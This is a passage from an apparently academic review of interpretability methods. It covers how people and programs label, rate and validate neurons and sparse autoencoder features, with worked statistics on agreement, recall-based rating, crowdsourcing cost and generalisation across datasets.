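Workers on MILANNOTATIONS had to write something for every unit, but in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) did not require annotators to name everything. They started with a network that recognises bird species. For each of 12 species, they trained a small extra network that replaces 4,096 of the original network's internal numbers with five features and gives almost the same score for the species. For every photograph, they kept the strongest features that together supplied 90% of the evidence for the species. They then made a heat map of the regions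 behind each of these features, producing about 1,500 maps in total.

Five annotators saw all the maps for a species together, sorted them into groups of their own choosing, and named each group, using names such as "wing" or "eye". The researchers asked them not to create groups of only one or two images, and removed the small groups that some annotators created anyway.

Annotators agreed closely on which maps to name. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of maps that both annotators in a pair named divided by the number that at least one of them named. The index averaged 0.79 across all pairs and species. For example, if one person names 80 maps, another names 85, and 73 are the same, the index is 73/92, or 0.79. Most maps got a name from all five people or from nobody. Annotators typically left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, depending on the species. Some of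 these highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background and looked like noise. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group.

The researchers then matched the two people's groups as closely as possible, using only the maps that both had named. When each group could match only one of the other person's groups, 78% of the maps fell into matching groups. The figure rose to 91% when one person's group could also match several smaller ones, so that "wing" could correspond to both "open wing" and "body". People therefore differed partly in how finely they divided the bird.

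Annotators agreed less on the names themselves. In the one-to-one matches, the names had the same meaning for only 57% of the maps, counting "beak" and "nose" as the same. Including partial overlaps, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raised the figure to 98%. The figures for naming, grouping and wording apply to successively smaller sets of maps, so they can be multiplied. When at least one of two annotators named a map, both named it, put it in matching groups and gave it equivalent names in about 35% of cases (0.79 × 0.78 × 0.57). This is approximate because the inputs are averages.

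Some of the agreement on groups would arise by chance. If two people each randomly put 70% of the maps into one group and 30% into another, their groups would match for 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the maps. The task was also narrow, since every picture showed a bird of a known species and birds have few parts with common names.

Because Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not sort the maps by feature, they could check whether people's groups reproduced the features. The groups mostly did not, since for each annotator only 48% to 58% of the named maps had the name most common for their feature. MILANNOTATIONS hides this problem because annotators see all of a unit's images as one set and have to summarise them. An annotator may find a single phrase for the set even if they would have split the images into several groups when sorting them freely.

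### Patterns in the texts that activate a neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave graduate students in language processing a similar task for neurons in the MLPs of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers call the weights that determine a neuron's value its key, and compute the value like that of a sparse autoencoder feature, but without an offset. They drew 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they computed the value at every position in every training sentence and collected the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest values. Each beginning ended at the position where the value was computed, so the students did not see later words when writing their labels.

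The students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 texts, described each pattern and marked the texts that contained it. They also classified patterns as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts contained at least one pattern. The pattern for one key in the first layer was texts ending with "substitutes". For a key in layer 6, it was a military topic with the final word "base" or "bases", and for one in layer 16, it was television shows.

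Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. The researchers checked this without annotators by removing the last word from the top 50 texts for each of 1,600 other keys. This changed the values less in the upper layers, as expected if keys there depend less on a particular final word.

One student annotated each key, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators, and there was no comparison with random texts. Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern is unlikely to appear three times by chance, but this is true only of rare patterns. A pattern present in 1% of sentences would appear in at least three of 25 random ones only 0.2% of the time. If 5% of sentences concern sport, however, the chance is 13%. A student looking for any of 20 unrelated patterns that common would find at least one in about 93% of random sets. The finding that every key has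 a pattern is therefore weak evidence by itself. The specific word patterns and the difference between layers are stronger evidence.

The form of the task also affects what annotators write. The students identified an average of 3.6 patterns per key. If they had written one sentence per key, as the MILANNOTATIONS workers did for each unit, they would have had to leave out some patterns or find a broader phrase for all of them.

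### Short labels for many features

More recent studies mostly ask people to describe sparse autoencoder features. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators summarised in one sentence what activates a feature. The researchers told them to cover every highlighted word and avoid descriptions that are too specific or too broad. They also gave examples, such as verbs related to decision-making and the letters "Ent" at the start of words. Such instructions may reduce differences in how detailed the descriptions are, since all annotators see the same examples. The study used the sentences to test how well people predict a feature's activity and compared the results with a language model's.

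Experts who label hundreds of features tend to reuse their phrases. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 labels that Marks and colleagues had written for features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The set contained only 235 different labels, with an average length of three words, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features.

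McCann measures how well a label identifies a feature in bits. With N features, identifying one takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, log₂ n bits are still missing after someone reads it. For example, identifying one of four features takes 2 bits. If two of the four share a label and the other two have their own, the labels leave an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits missing. For the 722 features, identifying one takes 9.5 bits and the labels leave an average of 2.85 missing, equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

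Shared labels may be correct. The 101 features come from different layers and parts of two models, and several may respond to plural nouns in general. The collection also has many features for singular and plural forms, which makes repeated labels more likely. McCann's totals also need some care, because the 470 Gemma and 277 Pythia features add up to 747, and the one duplicate McCann mentions does not explain the difference.

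The notes that the experts attached to some labels are better evidence that information was lost, because they record distinctions that the three-word labels left out. For features labelled "plural nouns", the experts noted algebra, scientific and coding contexts, several languages, and the prediction of "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a note with a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

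Agreement between annotators has to be interpreted alongside how specific their labels are. If everyone described every unit as "objects", agreement would be perfect, but the labels would not distinguish one unit from another. The MILANNOTATIONS workers used a varied vocabulary, which made their labels more specific but lowered their agreement.

### Which content people name reliably

People are most consistent about concrete things and their parts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to describe two features of an image network, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five photographs per feature, with the response in each region marked low, medium or high. The researchers excluded five participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Most of the rest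 named the branches and the water. The success rate for an arbitrary feature would probably be lower, because the researchers chose two recognisable features and excluded those five participants.

The same participants differed on which property of the water mattered. Some wrote about waves and texture, one about reflections, and another about colour. One participant mentioned only the bird's surroundings. The MILANNOTATIONS triples show the same difficulty with colours and arrangements of lines. A small set of photographs often cannot settle which property matters, because real water has waves, reflections and a colour at once.

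Repeated words are probably the easiest content to name in text, since an annotator can point to them, but Geva and colleagues did not measure whether a second person would report the same words. Topics give annotators more choice, because the same examples can fit both "military" and "air force bases".

People do much worse with properties that are not visible in the examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students sorted 500 features into fixed categories and disagreed on 14%, most often over whether a feature concerned meaning or prediction. Prediction features were defined by their correlation with the model's uncertainty about the next word, which nobody can see by reading the texts.

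## What people can judge or predict about a unit

People who describe a unit in their own words differ in phrasing and level of detail even when they see the same thing. Researchers can avoid this by asking annotators to judge a finished description or predict what a unit will do. Their answers are then easy to count.

### Rating a description against the top examples

In the most common rating task, people see a unit's top-activating examples next to a description and decide whether it fits. Researchers use the task mainly to compare labelling programs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a program that labels units in image networks without learning from human descriptions. The program uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score every image in a dataset against a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It then gives each unit the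 word that best matches the images the unit responds to.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found a good match for 65.5% on average. For a smaller set, they compared several programs' labels with each neuron's top five images and coloured the labels green for a match, yellow for a match that was too generic, and red for no match. They describe these ratings as subjective. The results of a crowdsourced study in the same paper also favoured their program.

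*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), the program that scored well above MILAN on final-layer units. DnD captions a unit's top images and uses a language model to find what the captions share. Crowd workers saw the top images with descriptions from several programs, rated each description on a five-point scale and picked the best. They picked DnD's description more than twice as often as the best competing program's.

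Both studies measure how well a description fits the images shown, but a description can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about the unit.

### Why top examples measure only recall

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, express rating tasks of this kind in a common notation. Let a_i be the unit's activation on input i, and c_i the fraction of raters who say that the description fits that input. Both become zeros and ones. A_i is 1 if the activation is among the unit's highest, and C_i is 1 if at least half of the raters said yes. The score is

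recall = Σ A_i C_i / Σ A_i

or the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. The name comes from treating the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, since recall is the share of active cases that a prediction catches. Inputs outside the top set have A_i = 0 and drop out of both sums, so nobody has to rate them. This makes the task cheap, but it also means that the score cannot change whatever the unit does on those inputs.

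The researchers illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds only to pets. The dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. In the table below, precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, measures the overlap between the inputs that fit the description and those that activate the neuron.

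| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because raters see only the two dogs and the cat, and both descriptions fit all three. To reject "animal", raters would need to see the bear, which fits the description but does not activate the neuron. Precision has the opposite weakness, since it gives "dog" a perfect score even though that description misses the cat.

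Raters who see only top examples also miss weak activations. They would give "Golden Gate Bridge" full marks for both invented units, which have the same top texts, although unit B also responds weakly to other bridges. Asking people to pick the best description may even encourage descriptions that are too narrow, because a detailed description that fits all the displayed images looks better than a simpler one.

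Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests for any measure of description quality. In the missing labels test, they take the correct labels for a concept and set a random half of the positive ones to zero, to imitate a description that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to imitate one that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall cannot pass the extra labels test, because adding positive labels never reduces the number of top inputs that fit the description.

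They tried 18 measures on image and language models, and only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and the last measure summarises precision across all levels of recall. Passing is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a measure is good. They classify the rating studies of CLIP-Dissect and DnD as close variants of recall, so the high ratings are evidence only about the top images.

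### Predicting which image activates a unit

People can also show that they understand a unit by predicting its response to something new. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and images that barely activate it. Participants then chose which of two new images they expected to activate the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Participants did not have to describe the unit, so differences in phrasing could not affect the result.

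The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image networks. They thought units might be easier to understand in larger networks or networks trained on more images, but found no such effect. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Participants did worse when the test images produced less extreme activations, which suggests that they had learned little about ordinary activations from the strongest examples.

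This design includes images that don't activate the unit, so it can catch some descriptions that are too broad. However, Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as roughly equivalent to AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active input ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, and AUC is one of the measures that fail their tests.

Suppose a unit responds to only 50 images in a dataset of 50,000, and all 50 show the Golden Gate Bridge. The dataset has 500 images of bridges, including those 50, and a participant thinks the unit responds to bridges in general. In each trial, the participant sees one image that activates the unit and one that does not. The participant has to guess only if the inactive image also shows a bridge, which is true of 450 of the 49,950 inactive images, or 0.9%. Expected accuracy is therefore about 99.5%, even though the unit does not respond to 90% of the bridge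 images. The IoU between the bridge images and the images that activate the unit is 50/500, or 0.1.

Researchers could make the task harder by choosing inactive images that resemble the active ones, such as other bridges. They would need some idea of the likely mistakes before choosing these images.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) also used the responses to develop an automatic score as a substitute for human participants. The score agrees well with the responses, and they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They found that networks with better classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. The score estimates how well people would do at the prediction task, so a unit can score well even if people's idea of what activates it would be too broad.

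### Blinded ratings of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders want to know whether the features are easier to understand than neurons, and whether one kind of autoencoder gives clearer features than another. Because they have a stake in the answer, the better studies don't tell raters where each unit came from.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared features with neurons from a small one-layer language model. One of the researchers rated them without knowing which units were features. He saw texts from intervals spread across each unit's range of activation, whereas most studies show only texts from the top of the range, and he rated 412 intervals in total. The rubric gave up to 14 points for criteria such as confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the texts, and how specific it was. The median score was 12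 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

Small differences in judgement cannot explain a gap of 12 points out of 14. But the study had only one rater, so it did not measure how closely another person would have agreed, and someone familiar with features may recognise them without being told.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) used more raters for a finer comparison. Its gated autoencoder uses separate steps to determine whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia 2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. The raters did not know whether a feature came from a gated or a standard autoencoder. They rated whether each feature was interpretable as "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2).

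Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, which is a fair reading because the interval includes zero and rules out a large disadvantage. The same group introduced another design in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), and their manual ratings again showed no loss of interpretability.

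Ratings of this kind need no written description, so they avoid a problem that *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) identifies in most evaluations of sparse autoencoders. These evaluations usually generate a one-sentence explanation of a feature and test whether a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity. If the prediction fails, the score doesn't show whether the feature is hard to interpret or the explanation is poor. However, two raters who both answer "yes" when asked if a feature is interpretable may have different ideas of what it responds to, and the study would still record agreement.

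### Scoring a description over all inputs

Researchers can cover strong, weak and absent responses together by correlating the unit's activation with the presence of the described concept. Over N inputs,

ρ = (1/N) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where μ_a and μ_c are the averages and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if activation rises exactly in step with the concept's presence, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

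The two invented units show what this adds. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts, two of which are about the Golden Gate Bridge. Both units have a value of 9 on one of these and 8 on the other. Two more texts are about other bridges, and on each of them unit A is at 0 and unit B is at 4. The other 96 are recipes, and both units are at 0 on all of them.

| Description | Recall on the top two texts, either unit | Correlation, unit A | Correlation, unit B |
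|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| bridges | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

All four combinations have perfect recall. The correlation is correctly higher for the narrow description of unit A and for the broad description of unit B. The margin for unit B is small because the unit responds about twice as strongly to one bridge as to the others, so neither description fits it exactly.

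Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), however, find in *SuperActivators* that activations along concept directions are often noisy, and argue that only the extreme tail of the distribution carries a reliable signal. *CLIP-Dissect* offers some practical support. Oikarinen and Weng tried choosing labels by cosine similarity over all images, and it did poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Cosine similarity is still one of the five measures that pass the sanity tests, so a measure can be sound when the concept labels are correct and yet do badly with the approximate labels that a program supplies.

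By contrast, *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labels based on extreme values miss information at intermediate activation levels, though it accepts that they are a good approximation for many purposes. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the purposes differ. Someone describing what a unit does has to account for weak activations, but can ignore them if they are unreliable and the goal is only to detect a concept. Even a detector should be tested on inputs that contain the concept but do not activate the unit, which top-activating examples never include.

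### What full coverage costs

Computing the correlation exactly would require a human judgement on every input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, worked out the price for Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters see a description and 15 images, and select the images that contain the concept. A task pays $0.05 and costs another $0.01 in fees, so one judgement on one image costs $0.06/15, or $0.004. The validation set of ImageNet has 50,000 images. With three raters for each,

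50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600

for a single description of a single unit. At that rate, checking one description for each of 1,700 units would cost about a million dollars.

The researchers reduced this to 180 images with three raters each, or 540 judgements, at a cost of $2.16. An earlier version of the study used 90 images with two raters each and cost $0.72. Raters now receive $1.80 of the $2.16 for checking a description, which is 7.5 times the $0.24 paid to people for writing three descriptions of a unit in MILANNOTATIONS.

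### How rater errors swamp a rare concept

Even spending $600 would not produce a reliable score, because most concepts are rare and raters make mistakes. Their estimated error rate is 13% in the earlier version of the study and about 23% in the CVPR 2026 version.

Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept and that one rater with a 13% error rate judges them all. The rater correctly marks about 44 of the 50 (87%) but also wrongly marks about 6,500 of the other 49,950 (13%), so fewer than one in a hundred of the marked images contain the concept. At the newer error rate of 23%, the rater would correctly mark about 39 images and wrongly mark about 11,500.

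Labeling errors can bring a correct description's correlation close to zero. If a unit were active on exactly those 50 images and silent on the rest, the correct description would have a correlation of 1 with error-free labels. Its expected correlation would be about 0.07 with labels from a rater who errs 13% of the time, and about 0.04 with a 23% error rate.

If three raters each err on 23% of images, as the newer estimate suggests, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is still wrong on about 13%. That is about the same as the older estimate of a single rater's error rate.

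### Choosing which images to show

Showing raters a random sample of 180 images would save money, but when 50 of 50,000 images are true cases, about 84% of such samples would contain no true cases, so nobody could estimate a correlation from them.

*Beyond Top Activations* uses importance sampling, which means drawing informative images more often than others and correcting for this afterwards. The best choice is to draw each image in proportion to how much it contributes to the correlation:

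q*(x_i) ∝ |ā_i · c̄_i|

where ā_i and c̄_i are the activation and the concept label after subtracting their averages. An image counts for most if the unit's response and the concept's presence are both far from average. Researchers know the activations already but not the labels, since collecting those is the purpose of the study. They therefore substitute estimates from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text. They draw 80% of the sample this way and 20% at random from the whole dataset.

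The correction multiplies each result by p/q, where p is the image's chance of being picked under random sampling and q is its chance under the procedure actually used. If the procedure makes an image 100 times more likely to be picked, that image's result counts for one hundredth as much. Because a fifth of the sample is random, q is never less than 0.2p, so no image counts for more than five times its normal weight. The random part also means that images SigLIP wrongly rates as irrelevant can still be picked.

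With this method, the researchers needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images and no rater errors, the average relative error of the correlation fell from 68% with random sampling to 9% where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, as it did for about half of the 2,048 neurons tested. The error was 27% where SigLIP did little better than chance.

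### Pooling the raters

The researchers combine ratings with Bayes' rule, which weighs them against how common the concept is. Let π be the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone rates it, η the error rate, and k the number of "yes" votes from m raters. The odds that the concept is present are then

odds = π/(1 − π) × ((1 − η)/η)^(2k − m)

Each "yes" vote multiplies the odds by (1 − η)/η, where η is the error rate, and each "no" vote divides them by the same factor. For an error rate of 13%, that factor is 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. With a prior of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes raise them to about 0.45, a probability of 31%, and three raise them to about 3, a probability of 75%.

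| Votes | 13% error, 1% prior | 23% error, 1% prior | 23% error, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Two yes | 31% | 10% | 37% |
| Three yes | 75% | 27% | 66% |
| Two yes, one no | 6% | 3% | 15% |

The last row shows the difference from a majority vote, which would label the concept as present given two "yes" votes and one "no". The study used a prior of 5%, and values between 2% and 20% worked about equally well. The researchers think this is because changing the prior mostly rescales the labels, and correlation does not depend on scale. They also tried a separate prior for each image, taken from SigLIP, so that result combines human and machine judgement.

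A test of the whole procedure used nine ratings on each of 600 images for 10 neurons and compared the results with ImageNet's labels. Pooling cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Pooling and the sampling method together cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy to about one-fortieth, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for the full study of 1,000 descriptions.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but their agreement in the study suggests that they do not. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.395 in the test. If all raters erred independently on 23% of images, kappa could not exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or about 0.29. Agreement was probably higher because some images are hard for everyone and others are easy. Raters would also agree with each other, and seem to be wrong, wherever ImageNet's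 label is doubtful.

Votes on a difficult image are weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researchers fitted an alternative model in which the error rate varies from image to image around the same average. With a 5% prior, three "yes" votes give a probability of about 36% under that model, compared with 66% under the simpler one. The researchers kept the simpler model because it estimated correlations slightly better in their tests. It may be good enough for scoring descriptions, but its probabilities for single images are probably too confident.

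### What the crowd found

The main study covered 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Raters judged descriptions of every neuron from five programs: CLIP-Dissect, DnD, INVERT, MAIA and Linear Explanations. INVERT searches for matching concepts in labelled data, MAIA uses a language model to run experiments on the unit, and Linear Explanations fits descriptions to the whole range of activations. The table gives average correlations.

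| Program | ResNet-50, human ratings only | ViT-B-16, human ratings only | Both networks, with SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| DnD | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

DnD had won its own rating study by a wide margin, but here it did no better than CLIP-Dissect, and with the SigLIP prior it came last. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weak results of DnD and MAIA to uneven quality and to their focus on highly activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific. The comparison with the earlier study is inexact because the researchers replaced the language model inside DnD. But the result fits the argument about recall, since a description can match the top images very well and still predict little about the rest.

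The lead of Linear Explanations is less certain than the last column suggests. The tested version uses SigLIP to choose descriptions, and a SigLIP model also supplies the prior, so the descriptions and the prior may share the same errors. With human ratings only, Linear Explanations still had the highest average for both networks, but its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either. The ImageNet validation images were also used both to generate most of the descriptions and to test them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using separate datasets for generating and testing, since a description may fit the images it came from better than new ones.

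All the averages are low, and the study can only partly separate the reasons. Rater errors reduce the correlation even for good descriptions. Many neurons also have no good short description. One in ResNet-50, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. Some neurons in ViT-B-16 were much clearer and scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibex.

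Agreement among the crowd workers was lower than in the test, with a kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, even though all of them had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Some descriptions were also impossible to judge, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity". When three of the researchers rated images for the 10 test neurons, kappa was 0.77, about twice the crowd's figure for the same neurons. Careful raters can therefore give consistent answers, at least for the clear ImageNet categories in the test. Crowd workers may also favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, such as the names of animal species.

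The researchers also scored descriptions with SigLIP alone, and the error was only about 15% higher than in their human study. In their test, this was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per description without a machine prior, which would cost $3.20. They recommend SigLIP alone for budgets under 100 judgements per description, a mix of human and machine judgement for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings alone for larger budgets.

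## Whether descriptions hold on new data and under intervention

A description based on a unit's top-activating examples also covers inputs that its author never saw. For example, "Golden Gate Bridge" implies that the unit will respond to new text about the bridge. People who want to control a model also take the description to suggest that changing the unit will change what the model writes. Researchers have tested both implications and found that many descriptions fail.

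### One neuron in three collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They then ranked the sentences within each collection.

Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and reported events such as an air battle or a band's new contract. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An annotator could write a sensible label for any one of these sets of sentences, but it would not fit the other two.

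To find out how common this was, the researchers prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. A random direction combines all 768 numbers with random weights. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern that covered at least three of the ten sentences. They knew which collection the set came from but not whether its sentences were random.

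| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they did not imagine most of the patterns they reported here. However, they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than any other direction.

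The patterns also depended on the collection, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. This average may come from fewer than 25 neurons, because the counts for the separate collections add up to 25 sets.

### Why each collection has its own pattern

The main explanation is geometric. Suppose BERT represented each sentence with two numbers, and a unit's value was the first. On Quora, questions about songs might be near (3, 5) and questions about exams near (1, 5). On Wikipedia, sentences about dated events might be near (3, −5) and sentences about census figures near (1, −5). The unit's top sentences would then be about songs on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia, although its value would be about 3 for both. Each list would look coherent because its sentences are close together in both numbers, even though the second has no effect on the unit.

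BERT's real vectors are consistent with this explanation. A simple classifier could accurately identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector. The researchers also measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched those between close neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so closeness may be only part of the explanation. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 per set for the strictest to 1.6 for the most generous.

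Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided sentences into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. In each of the four collections of sentences, 23% to 30% of pairs had a trend, and 1.9% had one in all four. That is far more than chance would produce across four collections, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in a single collection held in all of them.

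The study covers one model's sentence vectors, mostly from its final layer, so its figures may not apply to sparse autoencoder features. Researchers labeling those features should still follow its advice to check a label on a second collection of text before treating it as a fact about the unit.

### All and only the inputs described

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested neuron descriptions on sentences made for the purpose. The descriptions came from an earlier project in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4, rather than human annotators, describe 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL from their top-activating text. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Huang and colleagues drew 300 descriptions at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the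 best 0.6%.

They treat a description E as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧. The description is correct if, for every input q,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation. A description can fail because the neuron is silent on something it covers, or because the neuron is active on something it leaves out. To find failures of coverage, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

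The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions contain real information, but they are often wrong.

GPT-4's scores gave no warning of this. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although this is partly because all 300 scores were high. The researchers explain the gap with a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten texts, five from the top and five at random. If 0.1% of texts mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

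1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description would nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron ignores half of what it covers.

### Swapping a neuron's value

For their intervention test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly and that depend on the described concept. One task is to complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", copy the neuron's value, and substitute it for the neuron's value when the model processes the 2023 prompt. The model should output 2001 if the neuron carries the year. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron did not carry the year for this task.

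The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They also swapped groups of neurons within a layer, choosing them by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs. Except for numbers, choosing by description worked no better than choosing at random. Choosing by activity worked much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer held the information, but the descriptions did not identify the neurons that carried it.

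This result is evidence against using such descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. The descriptions may still be accurate about which inputs activate the neurons. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them may have no effect even when its description is perfect.

A feature in an image generator shows the same mismatch between inputs and effects. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a 2026 study of diffusion models, feature 10331 is active on pictures of human figures in various artistic styles. Images that the researchers optimised to activate it also show human figures. But when they turned the feature up during generation, they mostly got uniform grey-blue images. The label "human figure" describes the inputs well but would mislead someone who wanted to add people to a picture.

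Researchers also disagree about what interventions establish. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods which search for a direction to swap can create illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that this definition of an illusion would exclude even intuitive explanations, and they attribute the practical examples to Makelov and colleagues' training and evaluation methods. The dispute matters less for the neuron test, which doesn't search for a direction.

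### What carries over to descriptions by people

Huang and colleagues did not test human descriptions, so the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 apply only to GPT-4's. People might notice different patterns. The problem with the years also applies to people, because someone who sees only a neuron's strongest examples cannot know whether it would activate on "2001", however carefully they read. The BERT study is more direct evidence about people, since its annotators were human and the patterns they found changed with the collection.

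Vague wording also makes descriptions hard to test. One of GPT-4's descriptions is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves open whether the neuron should respond to 1995. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium. A simpler remedy would be to ask annotators to add a few inputs that should activate the unit and a few similar ones that should not. Other researchers could then test the label without guessing what the annotator meant.

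### Describing a unit by its effect on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on top-activating examples with descriptions based on the words a feature makes more or less likely. A language model wrote both kinds, and the researchers ran two tests on each.

In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passes if average activation is higher on the first five. This test is lenient, since one active sentence among the first five is enough if all the others are at zero. Because the comparison sentences are unrelated to the description, the description "animal" would also pass for a feature that responds only to pets.

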